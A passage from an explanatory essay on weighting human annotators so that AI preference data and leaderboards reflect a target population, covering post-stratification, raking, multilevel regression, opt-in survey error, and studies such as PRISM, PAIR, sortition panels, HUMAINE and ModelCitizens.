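where $n_c$ is the number of annotators in the cell and $m_c$ is the model's prediction. The number $k$, which the researcher estimates from the data, is large if cells tend to lie close to their predictions and small if they often stray from them.

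Suppose $k$ is 8 and the model predicts that 70% of older Welsh women without degrees prefer the longer answer. If the pool has two such women and both prefer the longer answer, the estimate is 76%. If the pool has 200 and 90% of them prefer it, the estimate is 89%, because an average based on so many people needs little correction. If the pool has none, the estimate is the predicted 70%, whereas post-stratification could not produce an estimate.

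MRP is therefore most useful when the developer wants to match many characteristics and the cells contain few annotators. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) lists reliable estimates for small areas among MRP's advantages. *Inference from Non-Random Samples Using Bayesian Machine Learning* (2021) contrasts MRP's stable estimates with raking weights, which can vary widely from person to person.

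Multilevel regression and poststratification can also keep distinctions that raking has to give up. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) compares the two methods on three existing analyses, one of which used a Twitter survey to estimate how many Americans change their name after marriage. For the raking, the researchers merged categories until each held at least 5% of the respondents, so they replaced the American states with four large regions, whereas the original models could use individual states.

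MRP still needs a joint distribution, because its last step requires the population share of every cell. Its prediction for an empty cell is also unreliable if the people in that cell are unusual in a way the model doesn't include. When every cell has hundreds of annotators, partial pooling changes the estimates very little, and post-stratification alone is simpler.

MRP is also harder for AI developers to use because it needs a separate model for each question, while post-stratification and raking give each annotator one weight that works for every question. Mercer and colleagues say MRP may be the best choice when a survey has one main outcome, such as an election result, but can be inefficient for a poll on many topics. A developer who wants to know what share of adults would find a particular chatbot answer harmful has one main outcome. But using MRP to train a reward model on 50,000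 comparisons would mean fitting 50,000 models, which would be impractical, and most would have only one annotator's judgment as data. Weights applied directly in the training loss are a more natural choice there.

### The people who never annotated

All three methods use the judgments of the annotators in a cell to stand for everyone else in it. They assume that, within each cell, people who annotate judge as those who don't would. Hartman and colleagues write this as

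$$Y \perp R \mid X$$

where $Y$ is the judgment, $R$ records whether the person is in the pool and $X$ is the set of characteristics that define the cells. In words, once you know someone's characteristics, learning that they are an annotator tells you nothing more about how they judge. Sarig and colleagues add a second condition, that everyone in the population must have had some chance of joining the pool. If a platform accepts only people with a bank account, no weight on its annotators can bring in the people without one.

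When the assumption fails, weighting can make the result worse. In the example, 80% of the older annotators without degrees prefer the longer answer. But suppose that people who do paid tasks online like long answers more than most, and the figure for all older people without degrees is only 60%. If the other cells are accurate, true support in the population is 52%. Post-stratification still gives 61%, because it multiplies the inaccurate cell's influence by 2.25. The unweighted pool gave 50%, which is closer only because two errors happened to cancel.

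The developer couldn't detect the mistake from the pool, because all the margins match and the developer has no judgments from the people who stayed away. Hartman and colleagues give an example from polling, interest in politics. People who follow politics are more likely to answer political surveys and also have stronger opinions, but population records often don't include political interest, so pollsters can't weight by it.

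### Evidence from opt-in surveys

The assumption is easier to believe when researchers choose people at random and most of them agree to take part. Annotators on data platforms, however, typically sign up on their own initiative. A 70-year-old who signs up to compare chatbot answers for money is probably more at ease with computers than most people that age, and may need the money more. Opt-in surveys, in which people volunteer for online panels, have the same weakness, and researchers have tested how well weights correct it.

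Mercer and colleagues collected more than 30,000 opt-in interviews from three companies in 2016. They compared the answers to 24 questions, such as whether people smoked or had voted, with figures from high-quality government surveys. The unweighted answers were wrong by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Weighting by age, sex, education, race and region reduced this to about 7.6. Adding political characteristics, such as party and voter registration, brought it down to 6 points at best, removing only about 30% of the original error.

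The choice of method made little difference. Mercer and colleagues tried raking, two more elaborate techniques and several combinations, and none was ever more than 0.3 points better than raking alone. (They didn't test MRP.) Choosing characteristics that relate to the question mattered more. Larger samples barely helped. With raking on all the characteristics, the average error was 6.3 points with either 2,000 or 8,000 interviews, but the margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5, which made the larger surveys look more reliable.

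A later comparison, Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, used nearly 30,000 interviews from 2021. Three samples were opt-in, and three came from panels recruited at random from lists of addresses. All six received the same weighting. Across 28 questions, the opt-in samples were wrong by an average of 5.8 points and the other three by 2.6. Most of the difference must therefore come from who was in each cell or how they answered.

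The way people answered seems to explain much of the error in the opt-in samples. Pew found that 8% of opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the address-based panels. Among Hispanic opt-in respondents, it was 19%. Pew calls these people "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully. The opt-in samples were also least accurate for Hispanic adults and people under 30, with average errors of around 11 points for both groups.

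These errors can be serious. In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes this result as almost certainly wrong. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the question, very few young people denied the Holocaust, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*. Weights make the problem worse if the group with the most careless answers is also short of annotators, because each careless answer then counts for more. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that methods for making nonprobability surveys representative generally assume accurate answers.

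Annotator pools may not have errors of the same size. Many platforms test their workers and remove careless ones, which should reduce bogus answers, but the people who pass may be even less typical of their age group. Survey results can also be checked against official figures, such as the share of adults who smoke, while no official figure exists for how many adults would prefer the longer chatbot answer. A developer could still ask annotators a few questions for which population figures are known, such as whether they voted or own their home, and check whether weighting brings the pool's results closer to those figures. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the weights on chatbot answers. An improvement would be encouraging but not proof, since the errors in Pew's studies varied greatly from one question to another.

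### Users or all adults?

Before computing weights, the developer has to decide which population the pool should match. Census figures for all adults, though easy to find, are the wrong target if the developer wants to know what users think, because users of AI systems tend to be younger and more educated than the public.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, measured how much this can matter. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month, recruiting them through the online platform Prolific. No census counts AI users by age and education, so Zou had to estimate their make-up. For each cell, the method multiplies the number of adults by the proportion of them who use AI:

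$$\text{users in cell } c \;\propto\; N_c \times r_c$$

The numbers of adults, $N_c$, came from the Census Bureau. Zou had separate adoption rates by age and by education from Pew, and used raking to estimate a rate, $r_c$, for every combination. So the target is partly an estimate, and it will go out of date as more people start using AI.

With weights that matched AI users by age and education, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of respondents and Gemini for 25%. The unweighted figures were nearly the same. When Zou raked the same answers to match all American adults, ChatGPT fell to 52% and Gemini rose to 31%. Across four such figures, using the wrong target population moved the results by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 0.6 for using no weights. It also reduced precision, making the weighted sample only as informative as about 620 equally weighted people instead of about 1,800.

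Age probably explains part of the shift. People who mainly used Gemini averaged 42 years old, and those who mainly used ChatGPT averaged 38, so giving older people more weight would favour Gemini. But many older adults use no AI assistant and so have no favourite. Weighting the sample to match all adults makes the older people who use an assistant represent those who don't.

The 100 annotators show the same effect. Suppose 80% of young people with degrees use the product, 60% of young people without, 50% of older people with degrees and 20% of older people without. The four groups then make up 36%, 27%, 17% and 20% of users, close to their shares of the annotator pool. Weighting the annotators to match users gives 51% support for the longer answer, compared with 50% without weights. Weighting them to match all adults gives 61%, but if a developer shipped the longer answer because of that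 figure, only about half of the product's users would be pleased with it.

All adults can still be the right target population. People who never use a chatbot may be harmed by its false claims about them or by its advice to someone who wants to defraud them, so a developer may well want their view on what the chatbot should refuse to do. Weighting a pool made up entirely of users can't supply that view, because non-users had no chance of being in it. The developer would have to recruit some non-users and show them the chatbot's answers.

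## What happened when preference data were matched to a census

A developer can weight annotators only if the data link each judgment to an annotator and include that person's age, education and other characteristics. Sana and colleagues note that public preference datasets rarely include such details. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, does include them, and later projects have used it or tried to improve on it. Researchers have matched annotators to a population when recruiting them, preparing training data or calculating a leaderboard.

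### Recruiting people to match the census

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific. Each participant filled in a survey and was then asked to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Nearly half of the participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, because the researchers wanted samples that matched each of these countries' censuses on age, ethnicity and gender.

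The target was 300 people per country, but the final samples had 386 people from the US and 341 from the UK, and neither quite matched its country's census. Cyberattacks interrupted some people partway through the task, and they came back after Prolific had given their places to others. Prolific also matched people to a simplified census that ignored combinations of characteristics, and if places reserved for people over 65 stayed empty for too long, it opened those places to other age groups.

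Kirk and colleagues then checked each combination of age, ethnicity and gender against recent census data. The UK sample was fairly close. The US sample had too many white, middle-aged people and too few in a combined category of Hispanic, Indigenous, Middle Eastern and other participants. For this check, the researchers left out non-binary participants because the census data had no such category.

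To improve the match, they removed people instead of weighting them, in effect giving everyone a weight of either 1 or 0. They tried to draw 300 people from each sample in census proportions, and took everyone available from any demographic cell that was too small. This left 243 people in the UK sample and 230 in the US one. The remaining differences from the census were at most about 7 percentage points, but the UK sample still had too few people over 65 and the US sample still had too many white people.

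In a sample of only 300 people, the quota for a demographic group can be less than one person. The quota for Black women aged 18 to 24, for example, was 0.83. Weighting can meet that quota by giving two such women a weight of 0.415 each. But it can't fill an empty cell, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to draw on. Kirk and colleagues add that removing people may make a sample less typical in ways nobody measured.

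The researchers did not match the samples on education either, which many pollsters also neglected in 2016. Of the 1,500 participants, 59% had at least a bachelor's degree.

### Letting different groups choose the model

In their third case study, Kirk and colleagues also used the two national samples to study how much it matters who gives the ratings. They drew a small group at random, found the model with the highest average rating in that group, and imagined that everyone had to use it. They then calculated how well this model suited the whole national sample and particular parts of it. They repeated the draw many times to compare ways of choosing the group.

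Representative groups of 100 people tended to pick models that suited the sample better than those picked by groups of 10, 20 or 50. Groups drawn from only one part of the population tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the US sample, for example, 100 men made a worse choice for the sample as a whole than 100 people of all genders. The mixed group's choice was at least as likely as the men's to reach any given level of satisfaction.

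White participants were an exception. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose better, on average, for the whole US sample than representative groups of the same size, although non-white participants were worse off. Kirk and colleagues don't explain this. White participants made up most of the sample, and they may have largely agreed on a model that also had the highest average rating overall. Including other people in a group of 100 would then sometimes change which model the group chose.

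The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared among the four opening answers. That is well above the 25% chance for a model no better than the others, but people still preferred another answer more than half the time. Weights can change which model wins without resolving this disagreement.

These results also come from treating the PRISM samples as if they were the national populations. They show what happens when part of a sample chooses for the rest, but they can't show how well the choice would suit people who never joined Prolific.

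### When the right answer isn't on offer

Larger samples can fill more cells. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta study for which the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. YouGov matched each country's sample on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the US. The study found a problem that neither recruiting nor weighting annotators can solve.

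Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to represent different values, such as religion and tradition, reason and social change, or a balance of the two. The fourth came straight from a Llama model. People in every country differed widely in the values they preferred. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

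This matters because annotators usually choose between model-written answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every answer is secular, a religious annotator can only pick the best-written one. That choice doesn't show whether the annotator wanted a religious reply, and giving the annotator ten times the weight wouldn't show it either.

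Zhang and colleagues found this problem in PRISM too. Too few of its answers expressed traditional values, or values that put economic and physical security first, for standard training methods to learn them. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once and told it to represent diverse values, the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%.

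They used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. They handled representation through recruitment, and describe the annotators as balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. "Balanced", like "representative", can mean either equal numbers from each group or numbers proportionate to the population. The two are almost the same for men and women but can differ widely for ethnic groups. If a group made up 10% of a country and supplied 20% of its annotators, using the data without weights would give that group an influence factor of 2. Anyone who wants the data to represent a country should therefore first compare the annotators with that country's census.

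Community Alignment makes it possible to study countries that PRISM barely covers. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset project on values in different countries, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards the West. Only nine PRISM participants were born in India and one in Brazil, and none lived in either country. *PLURAL* could use 53,988 of Community Alignment's rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil, even after excluding requests that annotators had not written themselves.

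### Copying the labels of underrepresented annotators

A developer can still correct the data after they are collected and before training. Eckman and colleagues do this with PAIR, a method that copies labels from groups with too few annotators. It starts from the post-stratification weight $P/S$, multiplies all the weights by the same number to bring them close to whole numbers, and rounds them. The labels of an annotator with a rounded weight of 3 then appear three times in the training data. The resulting data can be used with any training program, even one that has no setting for weights.

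Rounding the weights without multiplying them first can distort the groups' influence. The 100 annotators in the earlier example had weights of 0.50, 1.00, 0.75 and 2.25. Rounding these would give 1, 1, 1 and 2, so older people without degrees would have 33% of the influence instead of 45%. Multiplying by 4 first gives 2, 4, 3 and 9, which matches the population exactly but makes the dataset four times as large.

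Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation, where they could know the right answer. They started with 3,000 real tweets and counted how many of 12 people had labeled each one offensive. They then invented a population split equally between two types of people. Type A was less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely, by the same amount $\beta$. They created four sets of labels for each value of $\beta$ they tried, from 5 to 30 percentage points.

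| Training data | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Average error in the share who say "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Too few type B | 6 | 3 | −β/3 |
| Even more type A | 9 | 3 | −β/2 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 0 |

The last column follows from the design. If type A is $\beta$ below average, type B is $\beta$ above it, and there are twice as many type A labels, the average is too low by $(2\beta - \beta)/3 = \beta/3$. With the largest value of $\beta$, that is 10 points. (The error is smaller for tweets that almost everyone or almost no one finds offensive, because a share can't go below 0% or above 100%.)

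Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model used to classify text, on each set. They measured calibration, which is how closely the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive matched the share of people who had called it offensive. Models trained on unbalanced labels became worse calibrated as $\beta$ grew. Models trained on the corrected labels did about as well as those trained on representative ones, whatever the value of $\beta$.

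The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions, hardly differed between the four sets of labels. As with the joke about priests, the majority label usually stays the same, because an error of 10 points changes it only if between 50% and 60% of people would call the tweet offensive. A developer who needs only a yes or no may therefore gain little from correcting the pool, but one who uses the probabilities, for example to send borderline posts to a human moderator, may gain more.

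PAIR did not clearly improve the detection of hate speech. Only about 17% of the original labels marked a tweet as hate speech, and the results were too erratic to show a pattern. When Eckman and colleagues looked only at tweets that split the original annotators almost evenly, PAIR seemed to help with hate speech as well as offensive language.

The simulation tested weighting under the most favourable conditions, as its authors partly acknowledge, because only a person's type affected how they judged and the researchers weighted by type. Developers don't know which real annotators are "quick to take offence", so they would have to weight by something like age and hope that it is closely related to type. If the pool already had the right mix of ages, every weight would be 1 and the error would remain. The simulation shows that copying labels works when the developer has the right characteristic,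 but not how often age, gender or education is the right one.

### Drawing a panel by lottery

Sana and colleagues used real annotators and selected them by sortition, a lottery with quotas that is often used to make citizens' assemblies resemble the public. From 1,394 PRISM participants, they drew a panel of 145 people who resembled US adults. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each group's share of the panel to differ from its target by up to a tenth of the target. With these quotas, 145 was the largest panel they could form.

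Many panels can satisfy the quotas, so the researchers used a procedure called LEXIMIN to set each panel's chance of being chosen. It raises the lowest selection chance of anyone in the pool as far as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. It also gives people with the same characteristics the same chance.

For the Hard Panel, they used the lottery to draw one panel and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. For the Soft Panel, they kept everyone and weighted each person by their chance of being selected in the lottery. In both cases, they first averaged the loss over each person's comparisons.

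The Soft Panel's weights are closely related to correction factors. In the earlier pool of 1,000 annotators, a minority made up 5% of the population but only 20 annotators. A panel of 100 would need five of them, so each would have a 25% chance of selection. The other 980 annotators would fill the remaining 95 places, so each would have a 9.7% chance. A minority member is therefore about 2.6 times as likely to be selected, which is also the ratio of the two groups' correction factors, 2.5 and 0.97. When there are several characteristics, the quotas apply to each one separately, as the margins do in raking, so combinations such as religion and age may not match the population.

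Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's loss is the average of the losses of all the Hard Panels the lottery could produce. Let $L_i$ be person $i$'s average loss, $k$ the number of people on a panel and $\pi_i$ person $i$'s chance of selection. The loss for one panel is

$$L_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \text{ on panel}} L_i$$

Over many draws, person $i$ is on the panel in a fraction $\pi_i$ of them, so the average over all draws is

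$$E[L_{\text{hard}}] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \pi_i L_i$$

Every panel has exactly $k$ members, so the chances of selection add up to $k$. The right-hand side is therefore the average of everyone's loss weighted by $\pi_i$, which is how the Soft Panel's loss is defined.

To test the result, the researchers trained Llama models on the Hard Panel, the Soft Panel, the unweighted full pool and the rebalanced US sample from PRISM. They judged the models against 75 principles for AI that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the answers from these models and from a Llama model with no preference training.

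The model trained on the Hard Panel beat the one trained on the full pool in 61.8% of comparisons, and the model trained on the Soft Panel beat the full-pool model in 52.0%. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative data bring a model closer to the public's values, and that ensuring representation when collecting preferences is better than correcting for its absence afterwards.

### Why did the smaller panel do better?

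The experiment can't support the claim about collecting preferences, because the researchers collected no new ones. They drew the Hard Panel from people who had already taken part in PRISM, so it is a correction made after collection, like the Soft Panel.

The proof also makes the Hard Panel's lead harder to explain. On average over the lottery, both methods give each group the same share of influence. If representation were the main reason for the improvement, the two models should have done about equally well, but the Hard Panel led the full pool by nearly 12 points and the Soft Panel by only 2. Their results need not match exactly, because the model that best fits an average of many panels is not the average of the models that fit each one.

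Luck is one possible explanation, because Sana and colleagues trained on a single panel and another draw might have done better or worse. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 PRISM participants gave very different rankings of the top models, and this panel was not much larger, at 145. The published margins of error don't cover this risk, because the researchers calculated them by resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, not by drawing new panels. The Hard Panel also came first with two smaller Llama models, but those results can't show whether a different 145 people would have done as well.

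The models also differed in how many times they were trained on the same comparisons, because Sana and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps and smaller datasets were repeated more often. The table shows the results for the largest Llama model. The number of passes follows from the amount of data, and scores range from 0 points for last place to 4 for first.

| Training data | People | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Average points |
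|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| Rebalanced US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, no weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

Models that saw their data more often scored higher. The researchers noticed that training had changed the Hard Panel and US sample models more than the others, so they retrained those two with fewer steps, and the ranking stayed the same. After about 12 passes through its data, the Hard Panel model still scored 2.44, well above the US sample model's 2.12 after a similar number, so repetition doesn't explain the difference between them. It may explain part of their lead over the Soft Panel and full pool models, because even the shortened training gave them about 12 and 7 passes, compared with 2 for the other models.

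The panel's quotas covered religion and marital status but not country, so a British churchgoer could take the place of an American one. Only 56 of the 145 members came from PRISM's US study, and 27 came from the UK. Yet this panel produced better results on a list of American principles than a sample recruited entirely in the US. Perhaps matching people on religion, education and employment matters more than matching them on country. That would support matching on more characteristics, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from luck.

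The Soft Panel's small lead over the full pool comes from a fairer test in some ways, because both models were trained on the same comparisons the same number of times. But Sana and colleagues both weighted people by their chance of selection and removed the extra influence of those who had supplied more comparisons. The full pool had neither correction, so some or all of the two-point lead could come from removing that extra influence.

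Two points is also a small margin for an AI judge. GPT-5.2 mostly gave the same rankings when it judged the same answers again, but this consistency doesn't show that the public would agree with it. Longer answers won 53.7% of the time, a bigger advantage than the Soft Panel had over the full pool. This doesn't prove that length decided the result, but something unrelated to anyone's values could easily produce a lead of that size.

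A stronger experiment would train on several panels from the lottery and on several random groups of 145 people, with the same number of training passes for each. If models trained on the panels consistently did better, representation would be the likely reason. Members of the public could also judge at least some of the answers.

### Adjusting a leaderboard to the population

Researchers who only want to rank finished models can adjust the scores instead of the training data. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific. Prolific supplies participants for such studies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. The study included 28 models and 23,404 participants in the US and UK, making it the largest attempt described here to match a leaderboard's voters to a population.

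Participants chose a topic and wrote to two anonymous models at once. After at least three messages, they said which model was better, or declared a tie, overall and on four specific qualities. Nearly all of them made only one comparison, so the study largely avoids giving more influence to people who make many comparisons.

Prolific recruited similar numbers of people from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation in each country. This oversampled small groups, much as Pew did with Hispanic respondents, so the researchers had to correct the overall result.

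They made the correction with a statistical model. It gives each language model a general skill, $\theta$, and an adjustment, $u$, for every demographic group. If the total advantage of one language model over another for a particular participant is $\eta$, the chances of a win, a tie and a loss are

$$\frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad \text{where } Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

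and $\nu$ reflects how often people declare ties. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with room for ties, though the skill scale differs: without ties, a one-point advantage means an 88% chance of winning instead of 73%. The adjustments use partial pooling, as in multilevel regression.

The population-adjusted skill adds each group's adjustment in proportion to the group's share of the population:

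$$\theta^{\text{pop}} = \theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_{\text{ages}} P_g u_g + \sum_{\text{ethnicities}} P_g u_g + \sum_{\text{parties}} P_g u_g\right)$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of three sets of adjustments from being too large. The adjustments within each set add up to zero, so $\theta$ describes an imaginary population in which all the groups in a set are the same size. The formula then adjusts $\theta$ to describe the real population.

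The change is often small. Suppose a language model has a skill of 0.50, with an adjustment of +0.20 among people under 35, 0 among people aged 35 to 54 and −0.20 among people aged 55 and over. If the three groups make up 28%, 33% and 39% of adults, the average adjustment is −0.022. Multiplying by $1/\sqrt{3}$ gives −0.013, so the adjusted skill is 0.487. Ignoring ties, the model's chance of beating an opponent with a skill of 0 falls from 73.1% to 72.6%.

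An adjusted score also differs somewhat from a poll result because it averages skills before calculating wins. Suppose model A has an advantage of 2 among 40% of people and a disadvantage of 1 among the other 60%. Its average advantage is 0.2, which the formula turns into a 60% chance of winning. But A would win 98% of the time in the first group and 12% in the second, or 46% overall. These numbers are extreme, and the statistical model starts from the assumption that differences between groups are small. The error in the real leaderboard is probably minor, but it would grow where groups disagree strongly, which is where weights matter most.

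Since the formula adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, the researchers need only the population shares for each characteristic separately. A 60-year-old Labour voter gets the adjustment for older people plus the adjustment for Labour voters, so the researchers don't need to know how many Labour voters are 60. But the effects don't always add up this way. When Petrova and colleagues studied how often people declared ties, combinations of characteristics explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups, depending on the country and the characteristics.

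### Where do the party shares come from?

Petrova and colleagues say that the population shares are census data, and that they limited the study to the US and UK partly because census data were available there. But neither country's census includes a question about party support. The political shares must come from another source, such as polls or election results, and the paper doesn't name it.

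The party shares could depend on whether they come from election results or polls. Election results leave out everyone who didn't vote, while poll results can change within months and pollsters ask about party support in different ways. The UK categories are Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green and Reform UK, which don't cover people who support another party or none. The researchers had to exclude these people from the population or assign them to a group, and either decision changes the other shares.

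The choice of source for party sizes probably has a modest effect on the leaderboard. Suppose two sources differ by 15 percentage points on the size of a party, and its supporters' adjustment for some language model is 0.20 higher than everyone else's. Switching sources would move the model's skill by 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.58, or about 0.017. That is unlikely to change the position of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first with a probability of 95.6%, but it could reorder the models further down, many of which had almost the same score. The paper doesn't show an unadjusted ranking beside the adjusted one, so readers can't tell how much any of the population shares mattered.

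HUMAINE also leaves out education. Kirk and colleagues describe people who do paid tasks online as younger, more educated and more comfortable with technology than the public, and correcting for age addresses only part of that difference. A future version of the leaderboard could include education, since Prolific has or can collect this information from its participants and both censuses record it. Including education would be easier than justifying the leaderboard's figures for party support.

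## Reasons for giving some groups more influence than their numbers

A developer who matches annotators to a population gives every group an influence factor of 1. Giving a group a higher factor requires a reason, and the usual reasons lead to very different shares of influence. The earlier example of a hypothetical minority illustrates the differences. The minority is 5% of the population, and 80% of its members call a chatbot answer harmful, compared with 30% of everyone else. The developer blocks the answer if the weighted result reaches 50%, which requires giving the minority at least 40% of the influence.

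### Influence in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much the decision affects how well their life goes, not how strongly they feel about it. On this view, one person, one vote is a special case that suits national elections, where everyone's stakes are roughly equal. Where stakes differ, equal votes can let people with little to lose outvote those with a great deal to lose.

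Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people with more at stake in a decision should have more say in it, partly because it seems disrespectful to put someone under the will of people whom the decision barely affects. They also appeal to autonomy, reasoning that because people decide alone on matters that concern only them, such as what to believe, they should have more say in shared matters when they have more at stake.

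Their most exact argument is a theorem about voting. Let $I_i(x)$ be how well off person $i$ would be under option $x$. Everyone votes for whichever of two options, $x$ and $y$, is better for them, and person $i$'s vote has the weight

$$w_i = \left|f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))\right|$$

The function $f$ can give extra value to gains by badly-off people. Without $f$, the weight is the amount the person stands to gain or lose. Suppose nine people would each gain 1 from $x$ and a tenth would lose 12. With equal votes, $x$ wins by 9 to 1, although it does more harm than good. With stakes as weights, it loses by 12 to 9. The weighted votes for an option add up to what its supporters would gain, so the option with the greater total benefit wins.

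The weights measure how much people have at stake but not which option they prefer, so people still have to vote. The weights also depend on which two options are being compared. Preference data consist of such pairs, so a developer who followed the theorem strictly would need new weights for every comparison.

A group's influence factor is its average stake divided by the population's average stake. If each member of the 5% minority has ten times as much at stake as everyone else, the population average is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45. The minority's influence factor is then 10/1.45, or about 6.9, and its share of the total influence is 34%. That brings the result to 47%, just short of what is needed to block the answer. A stake nearly 13 times everyone else's would be enough.

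Nobody has a good way to determine whether a ratio is 10 or 13. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 sets of tests for harmful AI behaviour. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the distinction. Even with a good severity scale, a developer would still need to know how much of a harm falls on each group. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle as a general guide, not an exact rule, but a rough guide doesn't settle the decision in the example.

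Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall that the principle also helped to justify excluding people without property from older voting systems, on the ground that politics concerned only taxpayers. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend weighting by stakes but consider a modern form of this worry, that the rich would gain votes through their investments. They answer that a large sum of money need not mean a strong interest. A few poor people who would lose a site important to their traditional way of life to a project may together have more at stake than a billionaire who has invested in it. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. A developer faces a version of this problem, because a business customer can put a figure on what a cautious chatbot costs it, while a person the chatbot insults usually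 can't put a figure on the harm.

### What members of a targeted group know

The argument from knowledge, based on standpoint epistemology, is that the people who judge most accurately should count for more if the aim is to find out whether an answer is harmful. For example, an answer may contain an old insult that only members of a minority recognise.

How much more influence minority members should get depends on how much more accurate they are. Suppose they judge this kind of harm correctly 80% of the time, other people do so 60% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. A member's vote for "harmful" multiplies the odds that the answer is harmful by 80/20 = 4, and a non-member's vote multiplies them by 60/40 = 1.5. One member's vote therefore shifts the odds as far as about 3.4 non-members' votes, because $1.5^{3.4}$ is about 4. If each member gets a weight of 3.4, the minority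 has 15% of the influence.

In practice, annotators' errors are seldom independent. If most non-members have never heard the insult, they make the same mistake, and asking more of them adds almost nothing. The minority's share should then be higher, and it should be 100% if non-members do no better than guessing.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected data that test the argument. They recruited 828 people in the United States through Prolific to judge posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They took 2,520 machine-written statements from an earlier dataset and added 4,302 versions in which GPT-4o wrote a conversation around the statement, making 6,822 posts. Three members of the relevant group and three non-members rated each post's toxicity to that group from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as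 toxic.

Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Some of that disagreement is chance, because each panel had only three people. If 60% of a group would call a post toxic, two three-person panels from that group, each deciding by majority, would disagree 46% of the time. But chance alone would produce disagreements in both directions equally often, and for several groups Suvarna and colleagues found that one direction was clearly more common.

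On posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people, non-members more often saw harm where members saw none. On posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members saw. The two kinds of disagreement were closer to balanced on posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Overall, non-members called posts toxic more often than members did. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become especially sensitive about some groups, which leads outsiders to overestimate the harm.

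Annotators don't always label posts about their own group more harshly than other annotators do. Giving Black annotators extra weight on posts about Black people would probably make a filter more lenient, while giving Asian annotators extra weight on posts about Asian people would probably make it stricter. This roughly fits the idea that members know which remarks do harm and counts against the idea that they are just easier to offend, though it doesn't settle who is right about any particular post.

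The researchers also trained a small Llama model on different labels and tested it on 669 other posts. Its accuracy was 64.3% before training, 72.3% after training on non-members' labels and 75.2% after training on members' labels. They took members' labels as the correct answers for this test too, so the result shows that non-members' labels are a poorer guide to what members think, but it can't show that members judge harm more accurately.

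A third version of the model, trained on the majority vote of all six annotators, scored 74.9%. Giving members half the votes instead of none raised the score by 2.6 points, and training on members alone added only 0.3 points more, or about two posts. If other data showed the same pattern, a developer could get most of the benefit without excluding anyone. Half the votes is still far more than the population share of a group as small as Jewish Americans, however.

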